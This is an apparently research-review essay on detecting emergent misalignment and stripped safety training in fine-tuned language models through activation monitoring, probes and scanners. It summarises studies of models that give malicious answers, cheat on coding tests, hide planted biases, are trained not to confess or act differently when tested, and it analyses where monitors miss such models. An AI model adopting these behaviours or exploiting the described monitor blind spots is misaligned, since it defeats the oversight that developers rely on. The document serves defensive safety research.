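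Most studies use emergent misalignment as their test case because it is easy to produce. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers have since produced the same effect with bad medical or financial advice. A related problem is that many altered copies of open models no longer refuse harmful requests because their safety training has been removed. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) cites a count of 8,608 such repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

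### Turning a concept into a score

A concept direction usually comes from two sets of prompts that differ in the concept. For harmlessness, one set might tell the model that it is a safe, responsible assistant, and the other that it has no safety constraints. The direction $d$ is the difference between the mean hidden states of the two sets at one layer, scaled to length 1:

$$d = \frac{\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}}{\|\bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}\|} \qquad\qquad s = \bar{h} \cdot d$$

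A model's score $s$ is the dot product of $d$ and $\bar{h}$, the model's average hidden state over a probe set of neutral prompts.

Suppose hidden states have only two channels, and their mean is (4, 1) for the prompts that ask for safe behaviour and (1, 5) for the others. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so $d$ is (0.6, −0.8). A model whose mean hidden state on neutral prompts is (2, 2) has a score of −0.4. If fine-tuning moves the mean to (1, 3), the score falls to −1.8, so the model has moved away from harmlessness.

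A single prompt gives a noisy score because the model's hidden state mostly reflects the prompt's topic. Averaging over 100 unrelated prompts makes this noise about ten times smaller, while any shift that fine-tuning adds to the hidden state on every prompt remains.

The features of a sparse autoencoder can also serve as directions, and the score is then a feature's average activation over the probe set. This requires no labelled prompts, but someone still has to identify the relevant feature.

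Either method gives each model a single score. Judging whether a model that scores −1.8 is misaligned requires comparing that score with the same model's score before fine-tuning, or with the scores of other models whose behaviour is known.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that would indicate misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 requests with answers, which were correct for some copies and incorrect for others. The requests came either from coding or from one of eight other domains, such as health, law and car maintenance. Each copy then answered 44 questions that might reveal misalignment, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and an AI grader checked the answers for malicious or illegal suggestions. Only the copies trained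 on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. It selected 1,000 features whose average activity on the 44 questions had risen substantially after fine-tuning, then tested them by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states. Ten features strongly increased misalignment when added to the original model and reduced it when subtracted from misaligned models. The most effective, which the team calls the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Many of the others respond to sarcasm.

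The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in these domains. The steering results are good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour. The separation is not a fully independent test, because nine of the misaligned models it classified had also been used to rank the features. Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model would have been enough to find the most relevant features, so the overlap probably matters little for this kind of misalignment.

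The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. The 44 questions missed this model, which scored 0% on them, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

Finding such a feature is harder if nobody knows what misbehaviour to look for. When the team repeated the ranking using prompts from the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 questions, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, but a person would have had to read through the list and recognise their importance. The team also notes that its case was relatively easy, since the fine-tuning was short and narrow and the misbehaviour was already known.

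### Seven directions for monitoring a fine-tuning run

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks a model every ten training steps. It measures seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each trait has five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and each instruction is combined with 30 questions. The difference between the two resulting sets of 150 hidden states gives the trait's direction. All the directions come from the model before fine-tuning.

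At each checkpoint, the model processes 115 neutral prompts. The monitor records how far each of the seven scores has moved from its original value, as a fraction of the length of the original mean hidden state.

The monitor needs labelled examples to learn which movements indicate misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, three of harmful material and one of ordinary mathematics. GPT-4o graded the answers of the resulting 624 checkpoints. For each model, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the share of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted share exceeds 6%.

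They then tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from 36 new runs on three other datasets. In 217 of these checkpoints, the measured share of misaligned answers was above 6%. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the other 251 (2.0%). The same test with other measurements gave these results:

| Measurement | Misaligned checkpoints missed | Other checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
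|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Seven traits, linear model | 16.6% | 21.1% | 0.936 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Length of the change in the mean hidden state | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Size of the LoRA weight update | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The meaning of the directions mattered. Screening with seven random directions missed 43.9% of the misaligned checkpoints, and screening with seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9%. A linear model did much worse than the random forest with the same seven numbers.

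The 2.0% false alarm rate comes from fairly easy cases. Only 12 of the 36 runs stayed below the 6% limit, and these appear to be the 12 runs on lists of numbers, which barely changed the models' activations. A harder test would use harmless training that changes a model about as much as harmful training does.

Nghiem and colleagues ran such a test with a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a harmless answer to each question, then fine-tuned separate copies of each model on the dangerous and the harmless answers. Training on the dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.46% for the harmless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmless training moved the seven scores 72% as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Over all 24 runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of the misaligned checkpoints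 and flagged 0.9% of the others. These results are the best evidence that it detects more than the amount of fine-tuning.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) uses a simpler but less convincing control. Syed fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code and subtracted each original model's mean hidden state from the fine-tuned model's. The resulting direction separated the original and fine-tuned models' activations with 99.6% accuracy. For the control model, which was trained on secure code, the accuracy was 50.0% and the effect size was zero. Almost any training should shift the mean hidden state a little, so an effect of exactly zero may mean that the control training didn't change the model at all.

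Syed also mapped directions from one model family to another. Subtracting a mapped direction often reduced the misbehaviour, but so did subtracting a random one. A screener should therefore derive the directions from the model under test or from its original version.

The trait monitor has similar limits. Without recalibration, the random forest missed every misaligned checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training it on labelled examples from that model cut the misses to 16.4%. The original monitors also missed about 22% when fine-tuning changed all the weights instead of using LoRA.

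Its success also depends on having enough bad examples. In a later analysis with more training datasets, leaving out all three sets of harmful advice raised the miss rate to only 7.6%, but leaving out the extreme-sports data as well raised it to 68%.

The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. Its scores measure change from the starting model, so they begin at zero however misaligned that model is.

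### Whether activations change before behaviour

Some of the evidence for early warning comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained models on datasets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of correct and incorrect answers. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 75% of the code was insecure, or when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong. Activation of the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

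An exploratory experiment with two small Llama models found a similar gap using a less specific measurement. The fine-tuning sets mixed good and bad medical advice, with 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% bad examples. The measurement was the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between each fine-tuned model's hidden states at layer 12 and those of a model trained only on good advice. At 5% bad advice, the distance was already 28% of its value at 100%, and at 10% it was 45%.

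AI judges read the models' answers to open-ended questions and flagged a meaningful share of them only at 100% bad advice. An automated search for more revealing questions closed part of the gap, and the judges began to detect misalignment at 50%.

The 28% figure is a proportion of cosine distance, so it doesn't mean the model was 28% misaligned. For small angles, cosine distance is proportional to the square of the angle, so 28% of the distance corresponds to about 53% of the angle. Part of the distance could also come from ordinary variation between training runs. Training a second model on good advice with a different random seed would show how large that part is.

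Both experiments compare finished models, so neither shows that activations change earlier within one training run. A model trained on 5% bad data may never do anything harmful. Its activations could have changed simply because it learned those examples.

The trait monitor gave almost no early warning. Among the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. This may be partly because Nghiem and colleagues trained the monitor to predict misalignment at the current checkpoint. They recommend using it to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test.

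### Scanning for removed safety training

Messenger's scanner, called AMS, tests whether a model still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests internally. Its main test uses 16 pairs of prompts, such as a question about building an explosive device and one about building a birdhouse. The scanner makes a concept direction from the two sets and measures how far apart they are along it:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu^{+} - \mu^{-}}{\sqrt{\big((\sigma^{+})^2 + (\sigma^{-})^2\big)/2}}$$

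Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average scores of the harmful and harmless prompts, and $\sigma^{+}$ and $\sigma^{-}$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 10 and 2 and both standard deviations are 2, the separation is 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5, gets a warning between 2 and 3.5, and counts as critical below 2. The scanner also tests for prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions) and for requests the model should refuse. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

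Messenger applied it to 14 models and gave each 20 harmful requests. The table uses the harmful-content prompts. "Abliterated" models have had their refusal direction removed. The last column shows the approximate share of harmful requests the model complied with.

| Model | Type | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 30% |
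| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Instruction-tuned | 4.80 | 2.87–8.01 | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Instruction-tuned | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 4.55 | 3.23–6.70 | 57% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Instruction-tuned | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |
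| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliterated | 3.33 | 1.82–5.27 | 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 100% |
| DarkIdol (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 97% |
| Dolphin 2.9.4 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Uncensored | 1.38 | 0.46–2.39 | 82% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | Uncensored | 1.32 | 1.22–4.08 | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 75% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 88% |

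Messenger recalculated the thresholds for each model from the other 13, so that no model influenced the thresholds used to judge it. With these thresholds, the scanner put 10 of the 14 models (71%) in the expected category. Always guessing "pass" would have been right for seven.

Two of the four errors are less serious than they look. The scanner rated Mistral 7B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, as critical, but Mistral complied with nearly every harmful request. It also rated the abliterated Llama as critical instead of the expected warning. The other two errors are real misses, since the abliterated Gemma and DarkIdol passed despite complying with almost everything. The scanner therefore caught only three of the five models altered to remove refusals.

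Across all 14 models, the correlation between separation and compliance was −0.55 (*p* = 0.043). The rank correlation was −0.42 and not statistically significant. Most of the intervals in the table are several units wide, and three of the separations lie outside their intervals, so a single scan of a model near a threshold is unreliable.

Another weakness is that the scanner measures separation on the same prompts it uses to define the direction. Even if two sets of $n$ prompts differed only by chance, their separation would be roughly $\sqrt{2D/n}$, where $D$ is the participation ratio of the hidden states. With 16 prompts in each set and a $D$ of 50, this is 2.5, which is above the critical level. The effect seems small in the base models, whose separations are below 1, probably because the two prompts in each pair share much of their wording. Measuring separation on new prompts would be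 fairer.

A second check compares the suspect model's direction with that of a clean version of the same model. The suspect passes if the cosine between the two is above 0.8 and the separation changes by less than 20%. Messenger reports that this check catches the abliterated Gemma, but its average cosine of 0.83 and change in separation of about 15% would pass. The cosine falls to 0.70 at some layers, so the result depends on which layer is checked. The study doesn't test how often harmless fine-tuning would fail the check.

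According to Messenger, neither check can detect DarkIdol. Its separation stayed between 4.0 and 5.5 at every layer tested, and its direction was largely unchanged. The model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones but complies with both. Messenger suggests that the fine-tuning changed how the last layers turn this distinction into words, but has not verified this. Asking the model a few harmful questions would have immediately revealed that it complies with them.

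### Reading the topic of the fine-tuning

If the original model is available, a screener can also try to work out what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this with random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning topic. They run 10,000 samples through both models, subtract the original model's middle-layer hidden states from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately at each of the first five token positions.

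One way to interpret the average difference is to insert it into a prompt that makes the model name a related word. Another is to add it to the fine-tuned model's hidden states while the model answers ordinary questions. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the first method produced words such as "culinary", and the second made the model write about cake baking when asked for a joke.

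These activation results helped an AI agent describe how 33 models had been fine-tuned. The agent could also ask the models five questions, and it identified the general topic or aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no activation results did so for only 39%.

A readable trace does not show that a model is harmful, since traces appeared in models trained to express a love of cats or play a word-guessing game as well as in misaligned ones. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting, because a model can reduce its loss by always representing a topic that all its training examples share. Removing the trace made the models worse on the fine-tuning data and made two of the three better on ordinary text. A harmless customer-service model trained only on refund requests would probably have a trace too.

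A harmful model may also leave no readable trace. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. When the two were mixed equally, the agent could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning topic, although some models also learned the intended false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace. The method therefore seems most useful for checking narrowly fine-tuned models, where it can suggest topics for behavioural tests.

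### Whether internal tools help auditors

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested whether tools that inspect a model's internals help to find a hidden behaviour. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behaviour (example conversations or invented documents about the model) and two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was correct.

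With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using activations. This tool has a second AI model write many pieces of text for the suspect model to continue, and the continuations can reveal what the suspect model learned in training.

Internal tools helped less, and only on some models. On models trained on invented documents and with the weaker method of preventing confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with the stronger method, they lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did particularly badly because it made them falsely admit to misbehaviour.

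Some of the failures came from how the agent used the evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the agent used the same tool and detected a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 investigations, up from 1. With either of two tools that used no activations, it detected the bias in 15.

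All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't show how often these tools would lead an auditor to wrongly flag a model without one. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

Anthropic used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In the audit, some descriptions suggested that the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in real use. Descriptions can contain false details, so auditors need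 to check them by other means. The tool gives auditors leads to investigate, but not a score that separates misaligned models from sound ones.

### How realistic the test models are

Most models in these studies have 14 billion parameters or fewer, and researchers trained many of them to misbehave. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are more capable, but researchers planted their misbehaviour too. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than misalignment that emerges gradually in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations.

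Emergent misalignment may also depend on incidental features of the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost immediately, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers removed that difference, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A detector trained on such models might partly learn to recognise answer length, so test datasets should match in length and style as well as topic.

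### Whether generic statistics carry any signal

No published study seems to compare effective rank, token norms or sink rate in aligned and misaligned models. Rank is also unlikely to reveal much about alignment, because effective rank, RankMe and the participation ratio depend only on singular values. These stay the same if all the hidden states are rotated together, so the measures contain no information about which concepts the directions represent.

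The four points in the earlier example lie in a plane and have singular values of about 4.2 and 1.4. If fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 2, at right angles to the plane, to every point, the singular values don't change with centring. Without centring, a third singular value of 4 appears, whether the new direction represents kindness or cruelty. Misalignment could still change the rank indirectly, but the rank alone could not distinguish it from harmless training with the same effect.

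Of the statistics that researchers have tested, the length of the change in the mean hidden state is the closest to a generic one. In the study by Nghiem and colleagues, it missed 24% of the misaligned checkpoints with a false alarm rate of 2%, which is surprisingly good for a measurement that ignores direction. However, it requires the original model, and its threshold came from labelled examples of misaligned models. It would probably do worse on the extreme-sports data, where harmless training also changed the activations a lot.

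*Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence for attention sinks. It compares how much attention each head gives the sink token in texts containing harmful answers and in texts containing refusals. As the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data rose from 0 to 50%, the number of heads that gave the sink more attention for harmful answers than for refusals rose from 553 to 580. This change is small, and measuring it requires labelled sets of harmful answers and refusals. The count also doesn't show whether the overall sink rate changed, since attention to the sink could rise or fall for both kinds of text together.

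*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that ten directions account for 60% to 70% of the variance in misaligned activations, and concludes that misalignment is low-dimensional. But a healthy model's activations can be even more concentrated. In the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B described earlier, a single direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance at a middle layer.

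The rank of a weight change can be misleading unless it is compared across different kinds of fine-tuning. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured the stable rank of the weight change in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The stable rank was 0.097 of its maximum after training on instructions, 0.093 after Wikipedia text and 0.094 after code, compared with 0.436 for a random matrix. Someone who compared only the instruction-tuned model with the random matrix might have mistaken the low rank for a sign of alignment training.

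Altaf also trained the model on people's preferences between answers, then repeated the training with a random half of the preferences reversed. Only the first version learned the preferences, but the stable ranks were almost the same, at 0.053 and 0.055. Training can therefore leave nearly the same stable rank whether or not the preferences are consistent. However, none of these models was misaligned, and the measurements are of weights, so the result doesn't rule out a signal in activations.

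The matched extreme-sports runs would be good for testing generic activation statistics. They provide 312 checkpoints from models that answered the same questions and differ only in whether the answers they learned were dangerous. Computing effective rank, norms and sink rate on these checkpoints would take little compute compared with the fine-tuning.

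## Setting an alarm threshold and deciding what an alarm justifies

An activation test gives each model a score. Someone then has to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm and how to respond when it does. Both decisions depend on how common the fault is, which the test doesn't measure.

### When faults are rare

In the main test of the trait monitor by Nghiem and colleagues, 217 of the 468 checkpoints were misaligned. The monitor missed 1.8% of these and falsely flagged 2.0% of the rest, so 213 of its 218 alarms (98%) were correct. A developer screening ordinary models would probably find a much smaller share of bad ones. If one in 100 were bad, then among 10,000 models the same error rates would produce 98 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about 33% of alarms would be correct. If one in 1,000 were bad, there would be about 10 correct alarms and 200 false ones, so about 5% would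 be correct.

The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

$$\text{odds after an alarm} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{miss rate}}{\text{false alarm rate}}$$

This monitor's detection rate is about 49 times its false alarm rate. Catching every bad model would raise that ratio only to 50, while halving the false alarm rate would double it. For an alarm to be right half the time, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of bad models.

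The 2.0% has a 95% interval of 0.4% to 4.4% (Nghiem et al.). If one model in 100 is bad, the share of alarms that are correct could therefore be between 18% and 71%.

If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance that a model is bad falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,400, provided the fault resembles those used to calibrate the monitor. When the monitor was calibrated without most of the dangerous examples, its miss rate was 68%. At that miss rate and the same false alarm rate, the chance would fall only to about 1 in 140.

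*The Verification Tax* (2026) describes a related difficulty in checking whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A mismatch is harder to verify when the model makes errors less often, and access to the model's internals helps only if it reduces the problem to a few unknown quantities.

### How many clean models it takes

If a test's true false alarm rate is $p$, the chance that it raises no false alarm on $n$ independent clean models is $(1-p)^n$. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use this to find how common a side effect could be if no patient in a small trial had it. Setting the chance to 5% gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

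$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Drug safety specialists call the approximation the rule of three, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The last column below assumes that one model in 100 is bad and that the test catches every bad one.

| Clean models, none flagged | The false alarm rate could still be | An alarm could be right as rarely as |
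|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 2.5% of the time |
| 12 | 22% | 4% |
| 40 | 7% | 12% |
| 300 | 1% | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 91% |

The first row matches Khilar's backdoor screen after rescaling, which flagged none of 6 clean models, and the third matches MIST, which flagged none of 40. The second row matches the trait monitor, which never went off in the 12 runs that stayed harmless. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later became misaligned. A single false alarm raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 models.

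A simple way to set the threshold is to use the highest score among the clean models. With *n* clean models, the next one has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of exceeding that score, or one in three if *n* is two. Wang's fine-tuning alarm had only two clean models, and it went off on every healthy seed. With 299 clean models, one can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, as long as one chose the statistic before looking at the scores.

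Running a test on clean models doesn't measure how often it misses bad ones. Even if the test catches all five known bad models it is tried on, its miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that, with only one to ten bad examples, adding many good examples to the training set produced a better probe on average than using equal numbers of good and bad. This improves the detector, but there are still too few bad examples to show how often it misses.

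### Why checkpoints and sibling models count for less

Neighbouring checkpoints in a training run have nearly the same weights, so if one has an unusual score, the next probably will too. Counting a run's 300 checkpoints as 300 separate clean models is therefore a mistake, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) calls pseudoreplication. The paper recommends summarising each run in one number. For an alarm, that number could record whether it went off at any point in the run.

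A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, gives a rough idea of how much correlated measurements are worth. If each group has $m$ members with a correlation of $\rho$, one divides the total number of measurements by

$$1 + \rho\,(m - 1)$$

With 20 runs of 15 checkpoints each and a correlation of 0.5 between checkpoints from the same run, the divisor is 8. The 300 checkpoints are then equivalent to about 38 independent models, and the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 8% instead of 1%. The reduction can be much larger. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), 400 runs on eight prediction tasks were equivalent to about 12 independent runs, because runs on the same task had a correlation of 0.675.

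Sibling models, which share a pretrained base, have a similar problem. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) counts only independently trained runs as separate evidence. If siblings had a correlation of just 0.1, 300 of them would provide about as much evidence about models in general as 10 independent models. They would provide much more evidence about how the test behaves on that base. A company that always fine-tunes the same base can therefore use 300 harmless fine-tunes of it to set its threshold, provided they vary in data and settings as much as its future ones will.

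Knopov and Shvai split the variance of a run's score into differences between runs and noise from the test items. Adding test items reduces only the noise, so a larger probe set can't make up for having too few models.

A false alarm rate below 1% is realistic mainly for monitors of small fine-tuning runs, because nobody can pretrain 300 frontier models to calibrate an alarm.

### Why thresholds need resetting

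A threshold can fail on a new model even if the score is still informative. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the unchanged trait monitor missed every misaligned checkpoint, but its AUROC was 0.83, so it usually scored misaligned checkpoints higher than sound ones. Lowering the alarm level from a predicted misalignment rate of 6% to 3.5% would have reduced the misses to 38% without any false alarms, but finding that level required labelled checkpoints from the new model.

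On Phi-4, another 14-billion-parameter model, the unchanged monitor missed nothing and wrongly flagged 7.4%. Calibrating on a model from the same family did not predict how well the monitor worked here, since the calibration had included a smaller Qwen model but no Phi model.

The training method also affects how quickly the hidden states move. With LoRA, they moved gradually over about 60 steps, while full fine-tuning moved them almost as far as they would go within ten steps. Long harmless runs can cause false alarms. In 626 steps of training on ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on the size of the main shift flagged about 69% of checkpoints.

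Adding a long harmless run to the calibration and the step number to the inputs fixed this. The new alarm caught every misaligned checkpoint in long runs on risky financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless ones. But the results were sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it from a probability of 50% to 40% raised false alarms for Qwen from 0 to 25%, and raising it to 60% made the alarm miss 26% of the misaligned checkpoints for Llama.

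It therefore seems best to reset the threshold, with new clean runs, whenever the architecture, training method or length of training changes.

### What "normal" is measured against

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes diagnosing AI models somewhat as doctors diagnose patients. It introduces a tool called Neural MRI, which scans a model's architecture, weights, activations and information flow for anomalies such as unusually concentrated attention. Its example of a healthy model is Gemma 2 2B processing a single prompt, "The capital of France is".

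Even on this model, the tool raised a warning about the weights and marked two other scans as notable. Jeong considers these results normal for the architecture. That may be right, but it can't be checked with only one model as a baseline. Jeong acknowledges that normal ranges don't exist yet and designed the severity ratings to flag too much rather than too little.

The tool then compared three models of similar size. Gemma spread its activation evenly over the layers, Llama concentrated it in the first two feed-forward blocks, and Qwen peaked early with more activity in the middle. Llama looks faulty when Gemma is the reference, and vice versa. Jeong therefore recommends comparing a model with its own earlier state or with a defined population from the same family.

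Comparing a model with its earlier state can also mislead. Jeong disturbed single components of three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, and counted how often the predicted next word changed. After instruction tuning, the count rose from 0 to 8 of 24 for Gemma and fell from 4 to 2 for Llama. So ordinary instruction tuning can look like damage in one model family and improvement in another, at least on this one prompt. The comparison also misses any fault the earlier state already had, which is why the trait monitor failed on models that started out misaligned.

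A better reference for a fine-tuned model is the same base model after fine-tuning on harmless data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) trains its reference model on harmless data from the same domain as the harmful data, so that changes due to the domain cancel out.

Jeong also describes a mistaken diagnosis. When Mistral 7B behaved erratically in a survival simulation with scarce resources, Jeong first classified the behavior as a disorder, then as a trait that appears under stress. Activation tests can lead to the same mistake. For example, Llama 3 8B has a sink rate of 0% on a single repeated token, which shows only that the input is strange.

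### Beating the loss and a short behavioural test

An activation test should perform better than any other check the developer could run with the same resources. For detecting damage from fine-tuning, the main alternative is held-out loss, which performed better in Wang's experiments. Loss is a weak alternative for detecting misalignment, since the training loss missed 47% of misaligned checkpoints. A short behavioural test is a stronger alternative, but Nghiem and colleagues did not include one among their baselines.

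A rough calculation suggests how well such a test would work. The trait monitor processes 115 prompts without generating answers. If a prompt has 50 tokens and an answer 200, the same number of tokens would cover about 23 answered questions. If one misaligned answer among the 23 is enough to fail a model, the test would catch a model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time in more than 99% of cases, and one that does so 6% of the time in about 76%. It would also fail some harmless models. After harmless extreme-sports training, the highest three-run average was 0.46% misaligned answers, and a model with that rate would wrongly fail about 10% of the time. The highest rate in any single harmless run was 1.4%, which would wrongly fail about 28% of the time. The monitor seems better near the 6% limit, but not for clearly misaligned models. Generation is slower per token and someone has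 to grade the answers, so counting only tokens somewhat understates the monitor's advantage.

Calibrating the monitor took 156 graded checkpoints per model, or about 11,000 graded answers if each checkpoint answered the 72 questions used elsewhere in the study. The monitor therefore saves work only if the developer later uses it on many more checkpoints in the same setting.

Short behavioural tests have already replaced some internal tests that take more compute. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used activation steering to find out which character traits a model expresses naturally and which it can be steered towards, which took about 13 GPU-hours per trait. A screen of 20 to 40 ordinary prompts gave the same classification for 92.5% of traits in one model and 88.5% in another.

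Showing that two tests are equally good also requires enough runs. In a case that Knopov and Shvai analysed, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of showing that two AUROCs were within 0.01 of each other. Even if the methods were identical, an 80% chance required twelve runs per method.

The best reason to monitor activations rather than behaviour is that a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Nghiem and colleagues leave such models to future work, so they have not shown that their monitor has this advantage.

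### Whether internal evidence can persuade anyone

Ryan Greenblatt argued in April 2025 that an alarm from a model's internals will rarely be enough to lead a company to do something expensive, such as withdrawing the model. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published the argument as *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*.

Suppose a deception probe responds more strongly whenever a model gets a fake chance to escape, but the model never does anything wrong. Greenblatt thinks this would not convince the people who matter, even if theory and experiments gave the probe excellent support. Evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

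Greenblatt still sees uses for internal methods. They could help find an input on which the model does something clearly bad, though enough searching might make any model look bad. They could support one interpretation of an ambiguous act, such as apparent sabotage. Staff who believe the evidence could tighten safeguards, and an alarm could trigger commitments a company made in advance.

A detector could also help choose between ways of preventing misalignment. In a comment on the post, Greenblatt says he would rather try several training methods and keep those that look better according to the detector than train directly against it. Both practices make the detector less reliable, because they favour misaligned models that evade detection as well as sound models.

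Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more hopeful. He has written that the opacity of models makes it hard to find definitive evidence of deception or power-seeking, which implies that seeing inside them could provide such evidence. Others point out, and Greenblatt accepts, that evidence can be useful to people who want accurate beliefs even if it doesn't persuade everyone.

The best argument for trusting an alarm without behavioural support comes from medicine. Doctors sometimes treat a patient who has an abnormal brain recording but no outward symptoms, because earlier patients with the same pattern became ill. Similarly, if an internal signal had repeatedly accompanied obvious misbehaviour in today's models, people might trust it in later models whose misbehaviour is harder to see. This seems right in principle, but it requires a record of many independent models, both bad and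 sound, and no such record exists. Until one does, it is reasonable on statistical grounds alone to doubt an alarm that has no behavioural support.

### A staged procedure

Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on how large a loss the response itself would cause. If 5% of alarms are correct, a response that prevents the harm is worthwhile only if the harm would be more than about 20 times as large as that loss. This is usually true for an extra behavioural test but not for abandoning a training run.

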